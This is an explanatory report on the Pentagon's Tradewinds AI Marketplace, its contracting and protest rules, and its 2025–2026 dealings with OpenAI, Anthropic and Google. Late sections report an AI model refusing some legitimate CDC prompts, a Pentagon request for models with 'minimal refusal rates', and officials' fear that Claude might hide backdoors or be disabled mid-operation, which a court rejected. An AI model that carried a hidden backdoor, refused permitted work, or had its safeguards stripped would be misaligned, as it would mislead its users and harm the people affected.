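How much this matters depends on the contract. For a small trial of inexpensive software, a full competition could cost the government more than it saves, and the maintenance chief may know better than any evaluation team what her mechanics will use. For a purchase that ties an entire service to one supplier for years, choosing the first video that looks good would be careless. In either case, she could watch all ten videos in under an hour and ask the best three companies for a short demonstration and a price. The rules allow this but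 do not require it.

### A small prototype that becomes a large contract

Now suppose the maintenance chief starts with a prototype agreement. The Air Force pays $800,000 to try the tool at one base. After the trial goes well, it wants to put the tool in every maintenance unit for $120 million.

Under section 4022, the Pentagon can award a follow-on production contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype and the prototype succeeded. If rating a video "awardable" counts as choosing competitively, a panel's view of a five-minute pitch is the only competitive step before a $120 million contract.

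The requirement that the prototype succeed is also less demanding than it might seem, because the Pentagon decides whether it did. The statute sets no general test of success and does not require an outside evaluator. An office that has spent a year on a trial and wants to keep the product will be reluctant to call the prototype a failure.

Because the production contract would cost more than $100 million, a senior official would also have to find in writing that using this authority is "essential to meet critical national security objectives" and notify the congressional defense committees. Under the U.S. Code, only a few officials can make this finding, including a military service's top acquisition official and the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The finding would be hard to make for a tool that summarizes repair reports.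 If the contract cost $90 million, the Air Force would need neither the finding nor the notice.

Rivals could fairly complain that they had no reason to compete for an $800,000 trial but would have competed hard for the production contract. Burkhart and colleagues, who are procurement lawyers, advise companies to consider the possible follow-on contract from the outset, along with the immediate award. They add that the law does not define which "participants" in a prototype may receive production work, so a subcontractor might qualify as well as the lead company. This advice is useful when the government has announced a particular prototype project, but much less so in the Marketplace, where a company makes its video before anyone has planned the prototype or any production that might follow.

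In 2018, the GAO applied this rule when it upheld a protest by the software company Oracle against an Army production agreement with REAN Cloud, a smaller firm that had begun with a prototype for moving military software to the cloud. The Pentagon had announced a ceiling of $950 million for the agreement, then cut it to $65 million. The GAO found that the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and that the prototype was not yet complete. Congress has since relaxed a related rule on notice, so the military may now award follow-on production even if its original request for proposals did not mention the possibility.

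A buyer can also preserve some competition by paying for more than one prototype. The Army bought prototypes of a vehicle for moving shipping containers from two companies, invited both to submit production proposals and chose one, according to PubKGroup, a legal news service for government contractors. This costs more upfront, but the buyer has two working products to compare and two companies that want the larger contract. An office could do the same by buying prototypes from two companies with awardable videos.

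The choice affects more than small firms and repair reports, since the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were also for prototypes.

### Who can challenge a purchase

A losing company's right to protest depends on the kind of agreement the buyer signs. If the maintenance chief buys the tool through an ordinary procurement contract under section 3458, a company with a sufficient stake can protest to the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, but it has fewer options if she uses an other transaction.

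The GAO does not hear protests against the award of an other transaction, because the agreement is not a procurement contract. It will consider only whether the agency was entitled to use that kind of agreement, which is how Oracle's case could succeed. PubKGroup's *You May Think You Have a Moral Obligation to Protest OTA Award* describes a protest the GAO could not hear, from a company that felt morally obliged to file it though it admitted the GAO might have no power over the case.

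The Court of Federal Claims can hear protests "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement", and its judges disagree about when an other transaction fits that description. In *Hydraulics International v. United States* (2022), the Army asked for white papers on upgrading ground power units for helicopters. Five companies responded, the Army chose two, and one of the others protested. PubKGroup reports that the court took the case because the prototypes were part of how the Army was working out what it needed to buy, which connected them to a possible procurement.

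Protests over the production stage have a stronger legal basis. In *Independent Rough Terrain Center v. United States*, the company that lost the production contract in the Army's container-vehicle purchase sued, and the court accepted jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster's *Court of Federal Claims Potentially Expands Its Other Transaction (OT) Bid Protest* (2024) calls that result consistent with earlier cases. The law firm was more interested in the court's reasoning, which it thought might allow more protests over the initial prototypes.

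Two rulings in 2025 then diverged. Blank Rome's *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs* (2025) recounts that in February, Judge Armando Bonilla of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss a protest by the missile maker Raytheon over a $648.5 million award in a program to develop missile interceptors. In his opinion, he complained of a "Sisyphean cycle" of disputes over the court's jurisdiction and tried to set out a standard that would let companies predict where to sue.

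In June, Judge Richard Hertling (2025) ruled in a case that Telesto Group had brought over the prototype phase of an Army business-software program. He concluded that the court's power to hear a protest depends on the project's stage. According to WilmerHale's *The Telesto Decision* (2025), the court can hear a protest at the outset, for example, but not during the prototype phase, when a "jurisdictional blackout" applies. Hertling acknowledged that there was "no present definitive answer to the jurisdictional puzzle", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025).

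He also applied a rule that requires a company to object to an obvious flaw in a solicitation before offers are due. CDAO states in its announcement that offices may buy "without further competition", so a Marketplace company that submits a video on those terms and objects only after a rival gets a contract may be too late.

Judges on this court don't have to follow one another's rulings, so a company's chances may depend on who hears the case. The matter was still unsettled in May 2026, when *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement* (McCarty, 2026) reviewed the possible routes through the GAO, the Court of Federal Claims and the federal district courts. McCarty writes that other transactions appeal to the government because they are more agile than traditional purchasing, and that legal challenges to them are increasing.

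Small firms that use the Marketplace's research section recently gained a clearer right to sue. In *Strategi Consulting v. United States*, decided on July 24, 2026, Judge Carolyn Lerner held that the Court of Federal Claims can hear a firm's complaint that the government failed to give it a third-phase award after it completed the first two phases of a small-business research program. Bradel (2026), in *Court of Federal Claims determines that it has bid protest jurisdiction*, considers this an important new ruling. The ruling lets a firm sue before the government has awarded the work, but it does not entitle the firm to the contract.

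None of these cases was about a pitch video, and the nine companies whose videos the maintenance chief never opened would face their own obstacles to a protest. A company generally has to show that it was an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. The nine could argue that they were prospective bidders because their products were awardable and did the same job. The government could reply that all nine had already been through a competition and passed it.

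Lawyers who favor faster purchasing see the older system's drawbacks as the greater problem. Wiley cites the GAO itself, which reported in 2022 that traditional purchasing was "incompatible with the fast speed at which AI technology is developed" and could deter small companies. That finding is a good argument for a shorter process, but not for telling losing companies less about the result.

Congress has kept another way to examine some of these deals. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must generally let the head of the GAO inspect the company's records. But a company is exempt if it has had no other agreement with a government audit clause in the previous year, and many of the newcomers Tradewinds is meant to attract would qualify.

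## From an awardable video to a contract

A military office can negotiate for an awardable product without another competition, but CDAO writes the contract only when it has a stake in the work. According to Tradewinds' *Customer Handbook* (2024), every other buyer must use the contracting office that already serves it. The Air Force maintenance chief who likes the repair-report tool therefore depends on a contracting officer who may never have bought anything from a video. ARI, which manages the Marketplace, offers to brief contracting offices and individual officers on the process.

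### Finding the product and opening a file

The maintenance chief can do the first part alone. She opens an account with her .mil address, filters the videos by focus area or company size, and writes to a company through the comment box on its video's page. She can ask for a demonstration before she has a budget. She can also request the "assessment package", which contains the company's answers on the form and the panel's scores and comments. Her contracting officer will need the package as evidence that a competition took place.

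In an ordinary purchase, an office decides what it needs before it picks a supplier. Under the handbook's steps, the chief selects a product first and then works out the scope of the job with the company. This saves time, and a company that knows its product can stop an office from asking for something impossible. But it also lets the seller help write the requirement that its product has to meet.

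The contracting officer has to document the office's market research. Tradewinds' *Acquisition Guide* (2025) tells contracting staff not to rely on the Marketplace alone when they check whether small businesses could do the work. But the guide also includes a sample memo that an officer in a hurry will probably copy. The only research in the sample is a search of the Marketplace, followed by the sentence "No further market research was necessary."

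### Choosing the type of contract

The contracting officer also decides what kind of contract to use. A simple purchase order would be enough for a $2 million purchase of finished commercial software, since the guide sets the ceiling for commercial products at $7.5 million. If the chief expects to buy more later, the officer can set up a standing agreement and place orders against it. For a trial of something unfinished, an other transaction may fit better.

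Tradewinds warns that other transactions, despite their reputation for speed, are not always quicker than ordinary contracts. Only an agreements officer with specific authority can sign one, so an office without such an officer has to find help elsewhere. Approvals also vary by service. In the Air Force, a senior contracting official can approve a prototype agreement below $100 million or delegate the decision. In the Army, the head of the contracting organization approves agreements worth between $50 million and $100 million, but needs written consent from a senior procurement official at Army headquarters. In every service, agreements above $100 million need approval from the senior procurement executive, and those above $500 million need approval from an under secretary of defense.

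Even a purchase order needs a file of around a dozen documents, including a statement of work, proof of funding and a memo on the price. The officer must also check that the company is registered in SAM.gov. A startup that didn't register when it submitted its video must do so now, which can delay a purchase everyone has already agreed on.

### Agreeing on price, rights and milestones

The guide includes sample emails in which a buyer and seller settle the terms in eight days. A program manager writes to a company on January 10. After several discussions, the contracting officer sends a draft statement of work on January 17, and the company confirms the scope, delivery dates and price the next day. The emails are a model for officers to follow, not evidence of how long real negotiations take.

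The officer still has to determine that the price is "fair and reasonable" and record the reasons. For an other transaction, the guide recommends evidence such as commercial prices and market data over the company's cost records. This approach saves a software firm from setting up government-style accounts, but it works best for products that other customers already buy.

The guide covers data rights much more briefly and refers officers to the department's intellectual property specialists. The maintenance chief would want to settle whether the company may train its models on Air Force repair reports, and whether the Air Force could take its sorted records to another supplier. These questions are easier to settle before the contract than after her mechanics depend on the tool.

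Milestones need similar care. Under one payment method for other transactions, the government pays a fixed sum for "completing specified tasks, not based on the success of the technology". A company could deliver every report and demonstration on time and still be paid in full for a tool that sorts repairs badly. A buyer who wants to pay only for good results has to write the tests into the milestones. Tradewinds also recommends that prototype agreements state what counts as success before any follow-on production. The law sets no general test of success, so this clause may be the only firm standard the product has to meet.

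### Finding the right kind of money

Congress provides funds for particular purposes, so an office can have money it can't use for a particular contract. If the contracting officer relies on the Marketplace's status as a call for research, the contract must use research and development funds, but a maintenance office mostly has operating funds. The officer could instead treat the tool as a commercial product, or sign a prototype agreement, which can draw on research, procurement or operating funds depending on the project's stage.

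Operating funds generally expire for new commitments on September 30, the end of the fiscal year, so an office that finds a good video in August may have to finish the whole process within weeks or wait for the next budget. The guide advises buyers to bring in their financial managers early.

### Getting permission to run the software

Even with a signed contract, the company cannot put its software on a military network until a security official outside the contracting office grants the software an authority to operate. The Tradewinds handbook states that the Marketplace does not replace this security review or the separate checks on export controls, foreign ownership and facility clearances.

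OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the delay. One of its products went through months of security testing before the Pentagon added it to the list of AI tools approved for unclassified work, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Tucker doesn't link the product to a Marketplace purchase, but a startup's tool would also have to pass a security review, and most startups have fewer people to handle it.

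A buyer can lose money at this stage. If the maintenance chief's 12-month license starts when the contract is signed, and the review takes five months, the Air Force pays for five months in which nobody can log in. She could avoid this by starting the license when the software gets permission to run, or by choosing a product that already runs on a similar network. The guide recommends asking companies about their status early.

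### Purchases on record

CDAO itself was the buyer in one of the best-documented purchases. In the spring of 2024 it gave Palantir, a large data-analysis company, a $33 million prototype agreement for a project called Open DAGIR, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon’s AI office awards Palantir a contract to create a data-sharing ecosystem* (2024). Palantir would operate a shared, government-owned data environment to which other companies could connect their software. CDAO planned to use it first in its effort to link the armed services' command systems. Quentin McCoy, the office's procurement director, said using the Marketplace had let Palantir receive the award in 30 days.

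Thirty days is fast for an agreement of that size, but CDAO probably did not start by browsing videos. When Palantir announced that it had awardable products, it named a mission command tool and a maintenance suite. The product behind the $33 million award shares its name with CDAO's own project, which suggests that CDAO had the project in mind before it had the video. McCoy's 30 days may therefore leave out a lot of earlier planning.

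By September 2024, CDAO had also used a special topic to seek logistics tools for Open DAGIR from other companies, according to Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024*. This fits the aim of opening the system to outside suppliers but doesn't show how well the prototype worked. A separate $480 million award to Palantir for the Maven Smart System came a day before the Open DAGIR announcement, and Nextgov/FCW did not attribute that award to the Marketplace.

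A much smaller purchase began in late 2022, when the Air Force signed a $50,000 contract with the startup Gladstone AI to build generative AI applications. The company's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, describes the work in the same yearly review. Gladstone had early access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and used it to build what Harris calls the first GPT-4 application deployed in the Air Force. Within a few months the company had built five applications and thrown away the first two. One application drafts hazard analyses for test flights. The engineers Gladstone interviewed had complained of eight-hour safety meetings spent partly on obvious risks, such as hitting the ground during a low flight, so the company designed the tool to suggest risks specific to each test.

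Harris credits the contract's flexibility for this result. Commanders of the Air Force's 96th Test Wing paid for the early contracts, and when he wrote, officials were preparing to brief the Secretary of the Air Force on the applications. He doesn't say what type of contract it was or how many days it took to sign, and his evidence of success comes from the seller's side.

His account is also hard to reconcile with the official description of the sale. In the review, Tradewinds attributes Gladstone's award to its product "Foundations of AI Training", which is a course. Bonnie Evangelista, who led the program, had told Federal News Network that a buyer could purchase the product a company had pitched, but not just anything the company offered. Harris and Tradewinds may be describing different contracts. If they are describing the same one, an award for a course led to a contract for a set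 of flight-test applications that the panel had never judged.

Other sales show that either side can make the first move. Macro Solutions, which uses AI to modernize old computer code, heard from an Air Force customer within days of its product becoming awardable and later won a contract. The polling company Morning Consult was wary of government work until CDAO approached it. It then used the Marketplace to sell a CDAO team access to daily survey data from 43 countries for assessing competition with China. Tradewinds gives no price or signing time for either deal.

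The Defense Health Agency told Tradewinds that a contracting tool it bought from Bidscale, a small company, had saved money and helped staff draft documents and evaluate proposals, but it gave no figures for the savings. Tradewinds chose all these examples for a review that promotes the program, so they are poor evidence of how a typical purchase turns out.

### What the yearly figures count

The table combines Evangelista's estimate from 2023, the fiscal 2024 review, and the later totals on the Tradewinds website.

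| Date | Videos submitted | Awardable products | Contracts | Reported value | Time to contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | Close to 400 assessed | Over 150 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| September 2024 | 967 | 395 | 32 | Over $200 million | 51 days (average) |
| 2025 review | No figure | No figure | 80 | $1.753 billion | 45 days (median) |
| September 2026 | 4,509 | 1,559 | No figure | $5.41 billion | No figure |

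Some of these numbers are ambiguous. In the 2024 review, Tradewinds gives 32 as both the number of contracts and the number of organizations making them, which is possible only if each organization made exactly one. For 2025, Tradewinds does not say whether the 80 awards and the $1.753 billion cover one year or the whole life of the program.

The submission figures make more sense as running totals. By September 2024, about 41 percent of submissions had become awardable. Over the next two years, companies added 3,542 submissions and Tradewinds added 1,164 awardable products, equal to about 33 percent of the new submissions. The rate may have fallen because passing became harder or because newer applicants were weaker. Repeat attempts could also explain some of the drop.

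Most awardable products have probably not led to a contract. If the 2024 figure of 32 refers to contracts, each for a different product, about 8 percent of awardable products had sold. Tradewinds has published no contract total for September 2026, when 1,559 products were awardable. The 80 awards in the 2025 review would be 5 percent of those products, but the award count is older than the product count. A company making a video therefore probably has less than a one-in-ten chance of a sale, unless it already has a buyer in mind.

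The reported value has grown much faster than the number of products. It rose by more than $3 billion between the 2025 review and September 2026, even if the review covers only a single year. Tradewinds has not published a breakdown, and a few very large agreements could account for most of the increase. The average award in the 2025 review was already about $22 million, compared with the $50,000 Gladstone started with.

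The $5.41 billion is based on the "total value" that buyers report for each award, which can include work the government may never order, so the Pentagon has not necessarily spent that much. The gap can be wide in federal AI contracts generally. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) cites its 2024 analysis, in which the government had committed $675 million to awards with a potential value of $4.6 billion.

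Spending data show much smaller sums for one legal route the Marketplace uses, commercial solutions openings, which are open calls for commercial products. Palantir received $27 million through these openings in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That was 40 percent of the unclassified money the department committed this way, which puts the total near $68 million. These data are compatible with the Tradewinds figures because the Marketplace also leads to classified contracts and prototype agreements, but the gap is a reason not to read the billions as money already paid to software companies.

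The program's claim to attract newcomers also depends on who counts as one. Tradewinds reported in 2024 that 88 percent of awards had gone to "nontraditional" vendors. Legally, a vendor is nontraditional if it has not recently held contracts under the government's full cost-accounting rules, so a large company can qualify. The 2025 review lists 221 "new entrants", nearly three times the number of awards, so most of them cannot have won one.

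### How fast is 45 days?

Tradewinds has published no figure comparable to the 45 days for software that the military buys in the ordinary way, so nobody can say how many days the Marketplace saves.

Tradewinds also does not define when it starts counting. It uses the official term "procurement administrative lead time", which federal agencies generally measure from the day they issue a solicitation to the day they award the contract. The Marketplace's solicitation has been open since October 31, 2022, so Tradewinds must start counting later, perhaps when a contracting office receives a request. The change from 51 to 45 days does not prove improvement either, because the first figure is an average and the second a median. One or two slow contracts can raise an average considerably without changing the median.

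A fair comparison would match purchases of similar size and type, because purchase orders can be quick however the buyer finds the supplier, while a competition for a $33 million data platform can take far longer. The comparison would also have to include purchases that fell through. Both Tradewinds figures cover only signed contracts, so they omit a buyer who spends six months looking for money and then gives up.

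For the company, the wait is longer than 45 days. If the repair-report video passes on July 30 and the maintenance chief starts the purchase the next day, at the median pace she signs in mid-September, about three months after the company uploaded its final version. The security review may still come after that. Even so, three months would be welcome to a startup that might otherwise spend as long writing a proposal that could be rejected. The saving may be largest for companies that already have a buyer, since they skip the proposal and don't depend on someone finding their video.

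### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders cannot watch the videos, but they can read a list of products that have led to contracts. Tradewinds' *Awarded Solutions* has 42 entries, each naming a company and usually a product. Palantir has seven entries and Scale AI, which sells data and AI software, has five, together more than a quarter of the list. The others include many small firms and a few universities or research institutes. None of the three AI developers that Wired named is on the list.

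The list's 42 entries cover about 35 different products, because some products appear more than once. All five of Scale AI's entries are for "Donovan", presumably because several offices bought it or one office bought it more than once. Tradewinds leaves out the buyers, dates, prices and contract numbers that would show which. It also omits classified awards, and the list has just over half as many entries as the 80 awards counted in the 2025 review.

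Company announcements can mislead anyone trying to fill these gaps. In September 2026, NT Concepts publicized the awardable status of PLANK, a tool for forecasting ammunition and other supplies. The company expected the status to make buying easier, but *NT Concepts' PLANK Earns Dual Tradewinds 'Awardable' Status* (Edwards, 2026) reports no sale. NT Concepts is listed among the companies with contracts, but for a different product, so a reader who checked only the company's name could conclude that the military had bought PLANK.

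Public spending databases such as USAspending.gov have much of the missing information. For unclassified contracts above a small threshold, they generally show the buyer, the date and the money committed. Bloomberg Government could therefore identify a $19.6 million CDAO award to Palantir for Project Hydrant. But no entry on the Tradewinds list has that name, and one of Palantir's seven entries gives only the company's name where the product's name should be. An outsider can't tell from these two sources whether Project Hydrant began with a video.

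The contract number would usually settle such questions, and Tradewinds already collects it. The Tradewinds handbook requires buyers to report the number to ARI, along with the customer, date, value and title of the video. If the program added the number to its public list, anyone could look up most of the unclassified purchases and check the $5.41 billion figure, which depends on buyers emailing their reports.

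Anyone can also use the Freedom of Information Act to ask a federal agency for records such as a contract, its statement of work or the memo explaining why the price was fair. However, agencies can black out trade secrets and confidential business information, and for other transaction agreements the law shields proposals and their supporting documents from disclosure for five years. A request also works best when it names the office that holds the records, which outsiders would first have to identify for most Marketplace purchases.

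## What participation means for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Wired named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as participants in Tradewinds, but "participant" can describe four different relationships with the military. A company may have submitted a video, have an awardable product, or have a contract, though not necessarily through the Marketplace. Military staff may also be using its model, sometimes under another company's contract.

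The table shows what is on the public record for each company in early December 2026.

| Relation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a video | Not established | Not established | Yes, because its listing required one |
| Awardable product | Not established | Not established | "Google AI for Cyber Operations" |
| Pentagon contract | Prototype agreement of July 2025; classified networks, February and May 2026 | Prototype agreement of July 2025; contracts canceled in 2026 | Prototype agreement of July 2025; classified networks, May 2026 |
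| Model in military use | ChatGPT on the Maven Smart System and, from August 2026, on GenAI.mil | Claude, from 2024 until its removal in 2026 | Gemini on GenAI.mil, from December 2025 |

"Not established" doesn't mean "no", since companies can ask CDAO to leave them off its public list.

### Listings of their own and through partners

Google's listing makes its cybersecurity product eligible for a contract, but Tradewinds lists no sale by any of the three companies.

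A model can also reach the military inside another company's product, even if its developer never submitted a pitch video. Gladstone AI, a Tradewinds vendor, brought OpenAI's GPT-4 into the Air Force in its flight-test applications.

Anthropic's Claude reached the military mainly through partners. In February 2026 it was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Palantir also sells through the Marketplace, but neither Axios nor Tradewinds connects those sales to Claude.

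In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) also added all three companies' models to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which federal agencies can order on terms already agreed. Awardable status on Tradewinds doesn't include agreed terms, so a buyer still has to negotiate them. News that a model is "on a government marketplace" could refer to either the schedule or Tradewinds.

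### The prototype agreements of July 2025

CDAO's largest documented dealings with these companies are the prototype agreements it made in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the four would help develop AI workflows for important national security missions. The public announcements contained little more. The details emerged in 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

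Under the agreements, the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of up to $800 million. The Intercept gives no figure for what the Pentagon committed, which could be far lower.

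Besides supplying software, the companies agreed to brief officials on their newest models, comment on the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of their own future products. Google would also describe how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible use. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on military missions and threats.

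A five-minute product pitch would have covered little of this. The arrangement also gives suppliers a say in their customer's strategy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The contracts' rationale for the forecasts is that developers have a clear view of the next wave of models. They probably do, but that is also a reason for the Pentagon to have someone else check their forecasts.

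The agreements may have come through Tradewinds, but The Intercept's account of the papers doesn't mention the program or explain how the Pentagon chose the four companies. CDAO ran both the program and the agreements, and it had opened the Marketplace's frontier AI area only two months earlier. That doesn't prove a connection, because CDAO could have used another open call. The route would matter if the Pentagon wanted to move from these prototypes to production without a new competition.

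The terms of use are clearest for Anthropic. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the usage policy for Claude's military users was looser than the commercial policy. By January 2026, the military policy allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

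OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the deal as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. Both could be accurate if the contract prohibits only what the law already prohibits, but the redactions make that impossible to check. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

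Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, sees a conflict between the companies' public red lines and the contracts, which mention refining models for "autonomous systems". She makes a fair point about how closely the companies were working with the military, but an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a weapon, and Anthropic's limit applied only to lethal uses. The agreements alone don't show that any company broke its own rule.

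### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Commercial models refuse some requests, usually for safety reasons. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, "P00003", under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work. The document defines these as models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both approved an expanded version of P00003 in a separate document dated February 6, 2026.

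OpenAI denies agreeing to the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the department had agreed to remove it.

The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point. A Pentagon spokesperson said the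 phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

Both sides say the Pentagon asked for such a model. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, because neither party has released the text that both say replaced it. The passage under the same heading is blacked out in the version OpenAI signed on February 27. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the government's reversals are documented in its own lawyers' statements.

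Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean only that a model shouldn't refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A military has good reasons to ask about weapons, just as a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But the phrase doesn't limit which refusals should be removed.

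### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

Claude lost its exclusive position on classified networks within months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its prototype agreement to those networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". According to The Intercept, the amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't yet include those companies' classified deals, so it is too early to compare them with OpenAI's.

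On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI systems on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

GenAI.mil is a website where more than 3 million military staff, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, in December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work also mentioned travel forms.

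The phrase "available to the military" can mislead, because a model may be open to one office's staff and closed to another's. In February, Axios described ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as available on unclassified systems, half a year before two of them appeared on GenAI.mil.

In these routes, the Pentagon's leadership negotiates with a few developers and staff then log in, whereas the Marketplace is built around an office finding and buying a product itself. The Air Force maintenance chief could already paste repair reports into ChatGPT Mil without a contracting officer. She would need the Marketplace for a more specialized tool, such as one that reads the reports automatically and tracks recurring faults across bases.

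An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil offers no way to connect other software to the models or to have a model work inside an email inbox. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is one official's account, but it suggests that startups still have room to sell those missing connections through pitch videos.

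Developers with a product already in place also have an advantage in speed. An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The Marketplace is much slower, even for a company whose video has passed.

### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Before 2026, Anthropic had an unusually strong record as a military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. The government gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government knew throughout that Anthropic prohibited two uses and did not treat those prohibitions as a security risk.

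The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic gave up all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic based its case for the two limits on what its models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways lawmakers never considered, so a promise to obey existing law would leave some surveillance unrestricted. He also said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular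 operation. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier's terms of service should not add further rules. It is also unclear exactly what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers, and administration officials told Axios that arguing over individual uses with a vendor was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Having to do this in the middle of an operation would alarm a commander.

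Officials were also troubled by a report that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies raising concerns. The court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that he did not object to that use.

The two sides' reasons are less opposed than their public quarrel suggests. A supplier that knows its product fails at a task should be able to say so, and a military should be able to refuse a product whose supplier restricts it. Amodei and Hegseth both accepted that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. They differed most on whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit for a technology that existing law doesn't yet adequately cover, and on whether a company or the government should decide when that limit is insufficient.

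Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

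### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to challenge each designation in a separate lawsuit. It filed both on March 9. Because the cases were separate, the company could win one and lose the other within a month.

The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation under that law in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27.

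In the Pentagon's four pages of written reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court found that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which was based partly on the company's statements to the press. The court held that punishing Anthropic for those statements violated the First Amendment.

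Lin found further evidence in the Pentagon's behavior. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". She found this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. The Pentagon could answer that it was worried about the contract terms, so better terms would have removed the risk. That is a fair answer in a contract dispute, but it fits less well with a law about sabotage.

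Outside groups have defended the Pentagon on operational grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agrees that national security shouldn't end judicial review, but argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". By this argument, a restriction the military might run into at a bad moment is a risk even if the supplier is completely open about it and sabotages nothing.

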